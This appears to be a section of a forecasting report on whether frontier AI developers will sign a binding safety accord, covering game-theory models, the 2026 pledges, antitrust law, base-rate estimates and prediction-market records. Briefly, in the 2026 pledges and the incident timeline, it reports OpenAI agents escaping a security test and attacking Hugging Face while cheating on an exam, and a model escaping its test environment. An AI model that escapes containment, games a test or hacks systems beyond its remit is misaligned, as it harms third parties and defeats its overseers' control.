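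Han and colleagues then let the two developers agree in advance to take safety precautions. The agreement holds only if both accept, and if one breaks it, its partner or an outside institution can slow it down as punishment. A developer that never agreed can't be punished. Adding these agreements produced more safe behaviour in the problem zone than punishment alone, without suppressing fast development where the risk was low. Some strategies in the model are conditional commitments, in which a developer takes precautions only if the other has agreed to.

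The result is encouraging for a binding accord, but the model differs greatly from a decision among five companies. It assumes that successful strategies spread by imitation through a population, which numbered 100 in the published examples. It also assumes that a disaster destroys only the reckless developer's gains. Rivals therefore don't benefit from a safer industry, and the temptation to free-ride in Barrett's model hardly arises.

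A newer race model comes closer to combining reassurance and temptation. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the model, which comes from a preprint by KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on risks from AI. The model has two players and four inputs: the gap between them, the advantage of winning, the cost of losing control of AI, and the uncertainty about whether there is a prize. In one outcome both players pause, and in another both race. In a third, which the preprint calls "Trust", both would like to pause but each fears that the other won't, so a credible signature from one could lead the other to pause too. In the fourth, "Subversion", the leader pauses and the laggard races to catch up.

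According to the newspaper, a larger advantage from winning reduces the scope for agreement more than any other factor, and the side that is behind stops racing at full speed when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful. The article applies the model to the United States and China. For the core five, this suggests watching the developers that are behind, since they would benefit most from a leader's delay.

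### The pledges of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, after escaping from a security test. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would do better if all slowed down. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter, also from July, asked Washington to support tools for slowing down later, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune (2026) that the companies wanted that option.

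Anthropic then moved without waiting for anyone. On 12 September its chief executive published Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which proposed three steps:

1. Independent evaluators would work permanently inside each developer, with access like an employee's.
2. Developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Governments would seek similar limits with authoritarian countries.

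Anthropic committed itself only to the evaluators. Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) found that promise credible because keeping it could hurt Anthropic, since the evaluators would see training processes and incident reports and could publish bad news. It also notes that the other two steps would bind Anthropic's competitors as well. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei as preferring regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily".

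On the day Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match Anthropic's embedded evaluators. This looks like a signing threshold of 1, but the timing may exaggerate Anthropic's influence. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Altman saying that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. The Hugging Face attack had also given both companies the same reason to act, so OpenAI might have made a similar promise a month later without Amodei's essay.

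None of the other responses included a commitment. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that this did not endorse any specific policy. He later said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If he meant it, xAI should find it easier to accept a duty that applies before release than one that applies during training. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed a version of the proposal.

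Seventeen days after the essay, all of the core five signed the White House Accord, whose text includes working with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The idea had spread from two developers to five, but without the employee-like access. The spread is poor evidence of Granovetter's mechanism, because Google, Meta and xAI were responding to a president's invitation as well as to their rivals' example.

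The original pledges also shrank as the companies carried them out. CNBC (2026) reported that by October Anthropic had arranged to embed staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, and was discussing pilots with METR and other non-profits. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and The American Conservative puts the price at $1 billion over five years. OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors. It had also just dismissed three employees, two of whom believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said they had broken its rules on sensitive information.

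In early December, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them full employee-like access, partly to protect intellectual property. So the pledges have so far produced real access, but on terms that each company controls. A binding accord would have to define that access, and a developer that matched a rival's one-sentence promise within hours might take months to agree on a definition.

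Funding could give developers a reason to join together that neither simple model includes. CNBC reported that METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff, and Anthropic said that money for evaluators should eventually come from a pool or from governments. If signatories shared the cost of a testing body, each new signature would make membership cheaper for the rest. Competition for staff could also lead a rival to copy a signature, even if it cares little about safety. Amodei writes in his second essay that Anthropic asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of its safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz worries, however, that applicants may exaggerate to please Anthropic.

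A delay is a harder test, because rivals can profit from it directly. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced on 30 November that Anthropic had postponed the main training run of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company also now waits 14 days before using each newly trained model for research on its successor's capabilities, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei encouraged other developers to take similar steps, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported within days of the essay, too soon to tell whether they would. OpenAI's halt in September was a response to its own incidents, so it doesn't count as following Anthropic. If a rival with no recent incident postponed a training run before Anthropic resumed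 its own, that would be the best evidence yet that restraint spreads.

Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the one Anthropic adopted alone. Caution about a new experiment may explain part of the difference, but the difference also roughly indicates how much more a willing developer will accept when the same rule binds its competitors.

### Conditional clauses in company policies

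Safety policies also contain conditions, but most of these let a developer do less if its rivals do less, which is the opposite of how a minimum-participation clause works.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties stronger safeguards to more capable models. Earlier versions included a promise to pause development if those safeguards weren't ready, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework let the company adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

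These clauses make sense for a company that doubts its pause would make anyone safer if a less careful rival went ahead. But under them, if one developer loosens its safeguards, a second may do the same, and a third can then cite both. An accord could stop this by binding every signatory regardless of what outsiders do, but the clauses exist to keep a developer from being held back while rivals go ahead. A developer with such a policy will therefore probably ask for an exit clause or a high minimum number of signatories.

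Anthropic's signing threshold, the number of other developers that must sign before it will, depends on what the accord requires. Anthropic accepted evaluators and a six-week postponement without waiting for others, but its policy makes a longer pause depend on how far ahead it is. For an accord about outside testing, a threshold of 0 for Anthropic and 0 or 1 for OpenAI fits their conduct in 2026. Thresholds for Google and xAI are harder to estimate because neither made a separate pledge. Meta mainly objects to outside control, so its rivals' signatures might not change its mind.

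A forecaster could reasonably multiply a developer's odds of signing by about 1.5 when a close rival publicly signs the final text. Google's chance with American backing would then rise from 49% to 59%. If the rival refused, Google's chance would have to fall, because the 49% already averages over both possibilities. Some of the increase after a rival signs reflects the fact that another company's lawyers evidently found the text tolerable. The multiplier should be closer to 1 if the accord already has enough members to take effect and imposes a long delay.

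### What competition law allows

The developers may not be free to reassure one another, because Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, including price fixing and agreements whose sole purpose is to restrict output. For agreements that are part of a legitimate collaboration, courts apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits against the harm to competition.

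A court could classify an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction on output, in which case a safety justification probably wouldn't make it lawful. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defence in 1978, when the National Society of Professional Engineers argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) raised the problem in June, after Anthropic suggested a coordinated and verified pause.

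An accord's antitrust risk depends heavily on how the duty is worded. Holland & Knight contrasts a joint promise to slow development with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. By the same reasoning, an accord that required outside testing but left release dates alone would be legally safer than one that imposed a common 30-day delay. Embedded evaluators require no agreement between competitors, so Anthropic and OpenAI may also have acted on that step first because their lawyers could approve it.

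Competition law also makes signing thresholds harder to discover. Developers would normally ask their rivals what they would accept, but Miller reports that Amodei sought a waiver just to let laboratories discuss joint limits. Five developers that would each sign if the other four did might therefore never learn that they agree. A government convenor could reduce the problem by negotiating with each company separately and writing a minimum-participation clause into the accord.

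The antitrust protection that government backing gives developers depends on its form. An exemption passed by Congress would protect them most. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection, because courts apply the rule of reason to qualifying joint research and companies that notify the authorities face lower damages. Competitors can also lobby together for a law, because American courts protect petitions to the government. A president's approval would protect them much less. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court held that officials' informal approval gave oil companies no immunity. An administration can decline to sue, but state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can still do so.

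*Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal for stopping work on models that fail tests for dangerous capabilities, compares four arrangements. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree to pause together under set conditions, or hire a single auditor and pause if any of their models failed. A law could also require each of them to test and pause. The proposal identifies competition law as a particular obstacle to coordination. A legal requirement largely avoids that obstacle, but it wouldn't involve developers signing an accord.

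Critics of OpenAI and Anthropic suspect that the large developers want rules that protect them from smaller competitors. If they are right, a court would have more reason to strike the accord down. The American Conservative already calls Amodei's plan a cartel.

In the earlier estimates, American backing meant political support, which is enough for a pledge or a testing requirement that doesn't change each company's release dates. But if a draft sets a common delay and Congress has provided no exemption, lawyers at all five developers will see the same legal risk, and the forecaster should lower all five probabilities together.

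## When a commitment would come

The signing probabilities given so far apply only if an accord opens for signature. The chance that one opens before the deadline is hard to estimate because, of the prominent texts since July 2023, only the EU's code of practice binds its signatories.

### Estimating from a record of zero

Laplace's rule, used earlier to correct signing rates, also works for an event that hasn't happened yet. If we count each year as a trial and leave the EU's code aside for now, the three years from July 2023 to July 2026 are three trials without a binding accord. The chance of one in the next year is then (0 + 1) / (3 + 2) = 1/5, or 20%. The Jeffreys prior adds half an imaginary success and half an imaginary failure instead of one of each, which gives 0.5/4, or 12.5%.

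Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, give the general formula:

chance next time = (x + a) / (n + a + b)

Here x is the number of successes, n is the number of trials, and a and b are the imaginary successes and failures. Laplace's rule sets a and b to 1, and the Jeffreys prior sets them to ½. Both are meant to express ignorance about how often the event happens. Laplace's rule initially treats every frequency as equally likely, while the Jeffreys prior puts more weight on frequencies near 0% and 100%, so a run of failures lowers its estimate further. Martin and colleagues find it suspicious that two priors for ignorance disagree about the same data. With only three trials, the choice of prior affects the estimate nearly as much as the record does.

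The starting date matters too. These are the estimates for the next year, as of early December 2026:

| Start of the count | Full years without an accord | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 2 | 25% | 17% |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 3 | 20% | 12.5% |
| Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 4 | 17% | 10% |
| Founding of OpenAI, December 2015 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% |

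The count should begin when somebody might realistically have offered developers such an accord. 2015 is too early, because it would add seven years in which nobody would have thought of one, and those years are of little use in forecasting 2027. July 2023, when developers first signed a joint safety text at a government's request, is a reasonable choice, but a forecaster could defend the dates on either side of it.

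Laplace's rule has another weakness when the trials are stretches of time. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, show that the answer depends on the unit. If we count 36 months instead of three years, the chance for the next twelve months rises from 20% to 24.5%, although nothing about the record has changed. Their correction, for an event that hasn't happened in T years, puts the chance that it happens in the next t years at:

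1 − 1 / (1 + t/T)

After three years without an accord, the formula gives a 25% chance of one in the next year, whatever unit of time is used. It also works with fractions of a year, so the chance is 23% after the 3.4 years from July 2023 to early December 2026.

All of these figures except perhaps the Jeffreys one are probably too high. Sevilla and Erdil warn that their rule does badly when an event is likely to take a long time and the record is short, which fairly describes a binding accord. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, a LessWrong discussion, objects that the original rule gives any new event a 50% chance in its first period. Few people in July 2023 would have given a binding accord a 50% chance within a year. But the discussion also argues that in forecasts about AI, advancing technology can make an event more likely each year. The risks that would justify an accord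 have grown since 2023, so the early years may understate the chance now.

The EU's code would have qualified under the model question if it had opened in 2027. Counting it as one success in three years doubles the Laplace estimate to 40% and triples the Jeffreys estimate to 37.5%. Leaving it out is defensible because the AI Act called for a code and fixed the date by which companies would need one. The count of zero successes therefore covers only accords that no statute called for. A forecaster who expects another legislature to call for a code in 2027 would need to add that chance separately.

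### From a yearly rate to a deadline

These rules give one number for a whole year, but the chance of an accord isn't the same every month. It probably rises after an accident and falls when officials lose interest. The hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that an event happens given that it hasn't happened yet, can change from month to month. To get the chance of an accord by a deadline, multiply each rate by the time it lasts, add up the results and put the total into this formula:

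P(accord opens) = 1 − exp(−total hazard)

The formula uses an exponential because an accord can first open only once. A hazard rate of 60% a year, sustained for a year, gives a 45% chance of opening rather than 60%, because some of the later hazard falls after the accord has already opened. The difference is small when the total hazard is small.

Suppose the rate is 15% a year. There are about 13 months from early December 2026 to the model question's deadline.

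| Scenario | Total hazard | Chance by 31 December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 13 months at 15% a year | 0.1625 | 15% |
| An incident raises the rate to 60% a year for three of the 13 months | 0.125 + 0.15 = 0.275 | 24% |
| The same incident, but only one month before the deadline | 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.2 | 18% |

Both rates are assumptions, since nobody has measured either. The 15% was chosen to lie between the two zero-event estimates, and the 60% is what that rate would be if a serious incident quadrupled it. The model question also covers only accords that open in 2027, which lowers the first figure to 14%.

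The 24% applies only if the incident happens. A forecaster who thinks there is an even chance of one in time to matter would average the first two rows, which gives just under 20%. But this makes sense only if the 15% is for a year without an incident. If the 15% comes from a record that already includes incidents, as the zero-event estimates do, adjusting for them again counts some of the same hazard twice.

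### What has set the dates

Legal deadlines have produced the most predictable signatures. The four developers that signed the EU's code all announced it in the three weeks before the AI Act's duties began. No comparable deadline is known for 2027. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that Trump's order of 29 September told agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and called for a proposed federal definition of the new term within 60 days. A definition might help drafters decide which companies an accord should cover, but it would not set a deadline for signing.

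Summits also fix a date, though they don't guarantee that anyone important will sign. At the Paris summit of February 2025, 61 countries backed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined, according to *4 Takeaways from the Paris AI Summit* (Jackson, 2025). If countries disagree and the date can't move, either the text or the list of signatories has to change. The G20 summit is the one most likely to matter in 2027. Britain will hold the presidency, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to put AI at the forefront of the discussions, according to Libnanews. An accord written for that summit would have a foreign convenor, so the American government's attitude would again be decisive.

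The effect of elections on when companies commit is harder to see. The White House Accord came five weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026, which may be a coincidence. Elections more clearly affect what happens to a pledge after it is made, since only some companies were willing to say after the 2024 election that they still stood by their promises to Biden. France elects a president in spring 2027 and Macron can't run for a third consecutive term, so his successor will decide whether the French government keeps working on the Paris Call.

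Incidents are the least predictable trigger, and the delay before a commitment varies widely. About forty clothing companies signed the Bangladesh Accord within a month of the Rana Plaza collapse. The American chemical industry took several years after the Bhopal disaster of December 1984 to create Responsible Care. One reason for the difference is that the unions in Bangladesh had already negotiated a text with brands before the collapse. If an AI incident happened when no draft existed, officials would have to write one while people were still paying attention.

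Drafting an accord takes time even when it carries no penalties. The Dumfries House Principles, which impose no duties, went through confidential discussions from September to December 2026, according to IT-Online. A binding accord would presumably take longer, because each company's lawyers would examine the clauses on damages and enforcement. If the three months of raised hazard began without a draft, a rate of 60% a year would be too high for at least the first month. A serious draft that several developers had already commented on would justify a higher rate even without an incident.

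### From the Hugging Face attack to the September accord

The summer of 2026 looks like a good example of an incident producing commitments, though the sequence looks less simple if it starts in June. According to Israel National News, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity exam. Within three months, all of the core five had signed something.

| Date (2026) | Event |
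|---|---|
| 12 June | Anthropic takes its newest models offline to comply with a US directive |
| 17 June | Altman asks leaders of the G7 countries for an international forum on AI standards |
| July | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face |
| 9 September | OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory safety rules |
| 12 September | Anthropic promises embedded evaluators and OpenAI says it will match this |
| Late September | OpenAI halts training again after a model escapes its test environment |
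| 29 September | All of the core five sign the White House Accord |

The wording of the Accord is the best evidence that incidents mattered. Business Standard reports that companies are asked to make sure their models don't hack or otherwise access technical systems in unintended ways, which is what OpenAI's agents had done. But Anthropic had disclosed similar cases by then, so the wording doesn't establish that the Hugging Face attack was the one that mattered. It is also better evidence of why the clause was included than of why the companies signed in September.

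Some of the pressure predated the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI and Democracies to Cooperate* (2026) reports that Altman told the G7 leaders in June that companies alone shouldn't decide the technology's future, and asked for globally accepted testing standards. That month the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models because of a possible security problem, a step Anthropic considered unwarranted. Google and xAI had already agreed to government testing in May. OpenAI's September request for mandatory rules continued what Altman had said before the attack, but was much more specific.

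A common cause could also explain both the attack and the pledges. More capable models are better at breaking out of tests, and they also give executives and officials more reason to worry. In that case the developers might have made similar promises in the autumn without any attack. The companies and the White House may also have wanted a voluntary text in place before Congress or the states imposed something stricter. These explanations are compatible. The attack probably brought the September promises forward, but there is no good way to tell by how much.

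Trump's conclusion from the incidents matters more for forecasting a binding accord. He said they reinforced his view that the industry can oversee itself, according to Israel National News. So an incident may make a voluntary text more likely and a binding one less likely, at least while the convenor prefers self-policing. The July attack had led to no binding accord by early December, but this is only weak evidence against the assumed rate of 60% a year, because the chance of an accord within three months at that rate is only 14%.

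The next trigger may be a threat to encryption rather than an escaped agent. In Infobae's *Google, Nvidia, OpenAI y Anthropic acordaron con el rey Carlos III* (2026), the AI researcher Stuart Russell points to warnings that the encryption protecting data on the internet might fail, and argues that companies can't go on deciding alone. But on 3 December the Trump administration repeated its assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography, CNA reported. A forecaster should therefore raise the estimated near-term chance of a commitment only when a government that could convene an accord starts treating something as an emergency.

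### Early and late signers

Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010), in *Voluntary agreements to improve environmental quality*, asked whether companies that sign an agreement on the first day behave differently afterwards from those that join months or years later. They studied Climate Challenge, a programme that the US Department of Energy and the electricity industry set up in the 1990s. Each utility chose its own greenhouse gas target for 2000 and reported its progress every year. Utilities faced no penalties and could leave at any time. The industry hoped to show that regulation was unnecessary, and Trump now similarly praises self-policing.

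Of the 132 large, investor-owned utilities in the sample, 62 signed at an official ceremony in March 1995 after more than a year of negotiations, 21 joined between late 1995 and 1998, and 49 never joined. Utilities that join a programme may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their emissions, so Delmas and Montes-Sancho first estimated each utility's chance of joining early, joining late or staying out. They then tested whether those chances predicted its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity from 1996 to 2000.

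Early joiners faced more political pressure in their states. They were also more likely to belong to the trade association and be among the biggest sellers in their markets, and they had already invested more in controlling air pollution. Late joiners had invested less than the utilities that never joined. Early joiners then cut their emissions significantly more than non-participants, while late joiners did not. Participants as a group cut emissions no more than non-participants.

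The direction of the result is clearer than its size. The paper gives a relative reduction of 14.1% for early joiners, but also describes an average utility falling from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, which would be a reduction of about 70%. The sample also had only 21 late joiners, and the statistical correction can't remove every difference between the groups.

The early joiners probably performed better because they had helped write the programme and had already started the work, not because they joined early. Similarly, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind promised at Seoul to publish safety frameworks that they already had in some form. The first-day signatures at the White House deserve less credit because a president was in the room and the text required little.

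A late signature on a voluntary text is therefore weak evidence that a company will change what it does, and slightly better evidence that it responds to pressure. If Google or Meta joined the Paris Call in spring 2027, a forecaster might multiply that company's odds of signing a binding accord by 1.1 or 1.2, and by more only if it also did something new, such as giving outside evaluators wider access. But an arbitrator or regulator can hold a late signatory to a binding accord as firmly as an early one, so early and late signatures should count equally, as they do in the model question.

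Most of the utilities' agreements also came early, with only 18 of 124 signed after the ceremony. Most signatories to the EU's code also joined at the start, but the Bangladesh Accord kept growing for two years after its initial signings. If an AI accord opened in October 2027 after negotiations with the core five, most of those willing to sign would probably do so before the deadline. If a campaign group or a single developer opened it, two months might be far too short to collect the signatures.

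### How timing distorts a forecast

Forecasters usually have to judge an accord before anyone has written it, and each may have a different text in mind. Earlier estimates put the average developer's chance of signing an American-backed accord at 72% for a mild text and 27% for a demanding one. A forecast that combines them should weight each text by its chance of opening for signature, which is higher for the mild text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the mild text has a 15% chance of opening, the demanding text has a 5% chance, and only one can open. An accord that opens is then mild three times out of four, and the average developer's chance of signing it is 61%, compared with about 50% if the two texts were weighted equally.

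The White House Accord's signatories are to work out standards in regular meetings, according to Business Standard. A developer could likewise sign a binding accord before its release duty is defined. Under the model question, that signature shouldn't count until the duty is defined, because nobody could enforce the duty before then.

A deadline can also fall just before the event. OpenAI signed the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. Suppose a forecaster had given an 80% chance that OpenAI would sign an international safety declaration that autumn. The Brier score would have been 0.64, which is very poor, with a deadline of 31 October, but 0.04 with a deadline of 30 November. The forecaster's understanding of OpenAI would have been the same. Asking about several deadlines reduces this problem. At a constant 15% a year from early December 2026, the chance that a binding accord has opened is 8%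 by the end of June 2027, 15% by the end of that year and 27% by the end of 2028. An accord that opened in January 2028 would miss only the first two deadlines.

Promised dates slip as well. Six of the first 16 Seoul signatories had no published safety policy on METR's list ten months after the deadline, and the White House Accord had no dates until two months after the signing. So if a government announces that developers will sign a binding accord in November 2027, a forecaster shouldn't treat the announcement as if the accord had already opened. A two-month delay would make the answer to the model question zero.

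## Forecasting methods used for signatories and their results

Forecasters have tried to predict AI safety commitments since at least 2023, mostly on public websites. Metaculus combines probabilities from its users. Manifold's users trade with play money, and Kalshi's and Polymarket's with real money. On these three markets, the price of a contract that pays out if an event happens serves as the event's probability. Political scientists have also built models of treaties and negotiations, and researchers now test language models as forecasters. For the report's model question, a useful method would predict the names of the signatories, their number or a date.

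### Summit pledges and the G7 code

In the Metaculus question *Will top institutions participating in the UK’s global AI Safety Summit make*, about the November 2023 summit, 43 forecasters estimated the chance of "concrete and meaningful commitments to advance AI safety". The question resolved No. Several developers had published safety policies ahead of the summit, so presumably these weren't judged concrete or meaningful enough. Two honest judges could easily disagree about that, so forecasters had to predict how the commitments would be judged as well as what the companies would do.

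In *How many of the AI developers who published safety policies*, RyanBeck (2023) asked Metaculus users how many of those developers would express an intent to abide by the G7's voluntary code of conduct before 2025. Only 15 people made a forecast, and the answer turned out to be one.

That count is strikingly low for a text without penalties, given that the core five signed 80% of the voluntary texts in their record. This is probably because the G7 count depended on each company making its own statement, while the hosts at Seoul and the White House collected signatures for a single occasion. If so, the 80% applies to accords with a signing ceremony, and forecasts for a text that companies can endorse at any time should start from a much lower figure.

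### A joint statement by three laboratories

Metaculus' *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* (2023), posted in May, is the platform question that most resembles one about an accord. It concerned whether the labs would issue a statement "committing to constrain their AI's capabilities" before 2026. Someone copied the question to Manifold, so the two sites' forecasts can be compared. Because it resolved No, each forecast has a Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome.

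| Reading | Site | Chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before June 2025 | Metaculus, 53 forecasters | 17.2% | 0.030 |
| June 2025 | Metaculus, 58 forecasters | 10% | 0.010 |
| 2 November 2025 | Metaculus, 59 forecasters | 0.5% | 0.00003 |
| Before 30 October 2025 | Manifold, 8 traders | 16% | 0.026 |
| 30 October 2025 | Manifold, 9 traders | 14% | 0.020 |
| 16 December 2025 | Manifold, 11 traders | 2% | 0.0004 |

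All of these scores look excellent, the later ones mostly because forecasters noticed that time was running out. The June forecast was reasonable, and it is a better test because six months remained. The probability on Metaculus fell 2.3 percentage points in the last week of October alone, while Manifold stayed at 14%. Anyone who noticed the gap could have bet against the statement on Manifold, but hardly anyone had a reason to because there were so few traders and only play money to win.

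The question's wording explains the result better than the developers' attitudes do. Manifold's *Will three or more Frontier AI Labs issue a joint statement* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google DeepMind as the laboratories that counted as frontier in April 2023. All four signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and their promise there to hold back dangerous models could be read as a joint commitment to constrain capabilities. But the question was still open a year later, so it evidently required a limit on what the models could do, rather than a promise to stop if they became too dangerous.

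The White House Accord would have raised the same problem if the deadline had been a year later. Hiscott and Hendrycks list six companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which were on the 2023 list, so the count would reach three. But under the Accord, companies are to prevent their models from hacking, which restricts the models' behavior but not their capabilities, so a strict judge would probably still say No.

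Metaculus also used the statement as a condition in another question, *3 AI labs constrain capabilities before 2026*, where 15 forecasters dated the arrival of artificial general intelligence to May 2030 if the laboratories made the statement and April 2028 if they didn't. The forecasters may have thought that the promise would slow development, or that laboratories would make it only if progress was already slow. Conditional forecasts can't separate these explanations. Metaculus annulled the May 2030 forecast when the condition failed, just as the model question voids the forecasts for individual developers if no accord opens.

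### Pauses in training

Questions about whether developers will pause, rather than sign an accord, show how much a deadline and a few words can affect a forecast. Metaculus' *Will OpenAI, Google DeepMind, or Anthropic announce that they are pausing* (2024) had a deadline of 1 January 2026. The forecast was 5% in October 2024, when the question had 82 forecasters, 2.5% in mid-2025 and 0.1% in November 2025.

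OpenAI announced a pause on 18 August 2026, seven and a half months after the deadline. After the attack on Hugging Face, it had stopped some reinforcement-learning training, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the pause covered deployment-focused training of OpenAI's latest models.

This pause by OpenAI probably would not have counted even if it had come in time. Manifold's *[Metaculus] Will OpenAI, DeepMind, or Anthropic announce a pause* required the company to cite safety, which OpenAI did, and allowed a pause of any length. But the pause had to cover "all training runs above a certain size", and OpenAI chose which runs to stop by their purpose and by model. A lenient judge might argue that the latest models are also the largest. The September halt, which covered the training and testing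 of OpenAI's most advanced models, came closer to the wording, while Anthropic's postponement of a single training run in November was further from it.

Other sites used looser wording or different dates:

| Site | What had to happen | Deadline | Chance given | Events in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | One of three developers pauses all training runs above a certain size | End of 2025 | 2.5% | All the pauses came too late |
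| Kalshi | One of four developers pauses work on any model, or any other AI research | End of 2026 | 13% | OpenAI's August pause fits |
| Manifold | A large technology company pauses or limits AI development | End of 2026 | 25% | Meta's delay of Muse seems to fit |
| Polymarket | Anthropic pauses training | End of October 2026 | 40% | Anthropic postponed a run on 30 November |

According to Longterm Wiki's *Kalshi AI Research Pause Market*, one trader found Kalshi's *AIPAUSE* contract strange because its terms are so broad, pointing out that companies routinely delay models over safety concerns. The rules also leave it to The New York Times to verify the outcome, so traders had to predict what the newspaper would report. Despite the broad terms, Solflare's *Will any of the major AI companies pause research for safety reasons* showed a price of only 13% in June 2026. If Kalshi counts OpenAI's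 August pause, that forecast gets a very poor Brier score of 0.76. Metaculus's 2.5% forecast for a similar event scores 0.0006 if its question resolved No.

In May 2026, Manifold's market *Will a major tech company publicly pause or limit AI development* had three traders and stood at 25%. A delayed product would satisfy its terms if the company gave safety as the main reason. Meta's months of extra work on Muse fit the terms better than OpenAI's pause does, because the terms set a minimum market capitalisation or revenue, and it is unclear how they apply to a company whose shares don't trade publicly.

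Polymarket traders seem to have been right about Anthropic's direction but wrong about the month. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Polymarket puts a 40% chance on Anthropic pausing AI training this month* (2026) recorded their price on 10 October. If no other pause counted, the 40% forecast has a Brier score of 0.16.

### Questions that name developers

Some Metaculus questions collect a separate forecast for each developer. In *Will the listed AI companies/labs pause any of their models*, jleibowich and will_aldred (2023) asked whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would each do so before 2025 because they had detected dangerous capabilities. Fifty-two forecasters took part. All three answers were No, so we can't use the outcome to judge whether anyone could distinguish the three companies.

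Metaculus' *Will leading AI labs have their models evaluated for dangerous behavior* (2024), which had a deadline at the end of 2025, is more informative because it covered more laboratories (17). OpenAI and Anthropic weren't among them, presumably because outsiders had already tested their models.

| Laboratory | Earlier forecast | Forecast in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 50% | 20% |
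| Microsoft | 25% | 4% |
| Meta | 14% | Not known |
| xAI | 11% | 3% |
| Amazon | 10% | Not known |

The 17 earlier forecasts add up to 1.6, so the forecasters expected between one and two laboratories to qualify. A list like this gives both names and an expected number.

In May 2026, four months after the deadline, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had agreed to let the American government test their models. All three were among the four laboratories that forecasters had ranked highest. The forecasters had been asked about a completed test, not an agreement to be tested, and the question may have been about a different evaluator. Still, the ranking matched these agreements better than the probabilities did, which had fallen to 20%, 4% and 3% seven months before the companies signed. For the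 model question, this is a reason to trust a crowd's ranking of developers more than its estimates of when they will act.

A Manifold question about OpenAI comes even closer to a pre-deployment obligation. Traders estimated the chance that by 2026 the company would promise to delay a release if ARC Evals (now METR) thought the model was dangerous. They put it at 13% in one copy of the market and 28% in another. Both figures are low for a company that has signed every voluntary text it was offered, and the obvious difference is that this promise would give an outside group a veto. However, these estimates come from play-money markets and cover only one company's promise.

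### Questions still open in 2026

None of the open questions found on these sites covers a binding accord among developers or asks who would sign one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records about AI, doesn't seem to have published such a forecast either. These questions come nearest:

| Event | Site | Chance | Difference from the model question |
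|---|---|---|---|
| The chief executive of OpenAI, Meta or Alphabet commits to specific limits on AI autonomy before 2027 | Metaculus | 10% (July 2026) | One executive's promise is enough, and it needn't be binding |
| Every frontier laboratory works with another on safety research on 1 January 2030 | Metaculus | 11% | Joint research places no duty on a release |
| A developer releases a frontier model in 2029 without outside evaluation | Metaculus | 75% | It concerns conduct, not signatures |
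| The US government imposes a new AI safety requirement in 2026 | Manifold | 26% (May 2026) | Nobody has to sign |
| The US and China agree to restrict frontier research before 2027 | Manifold | 6% (March 2026) | Governments sign, not companies |

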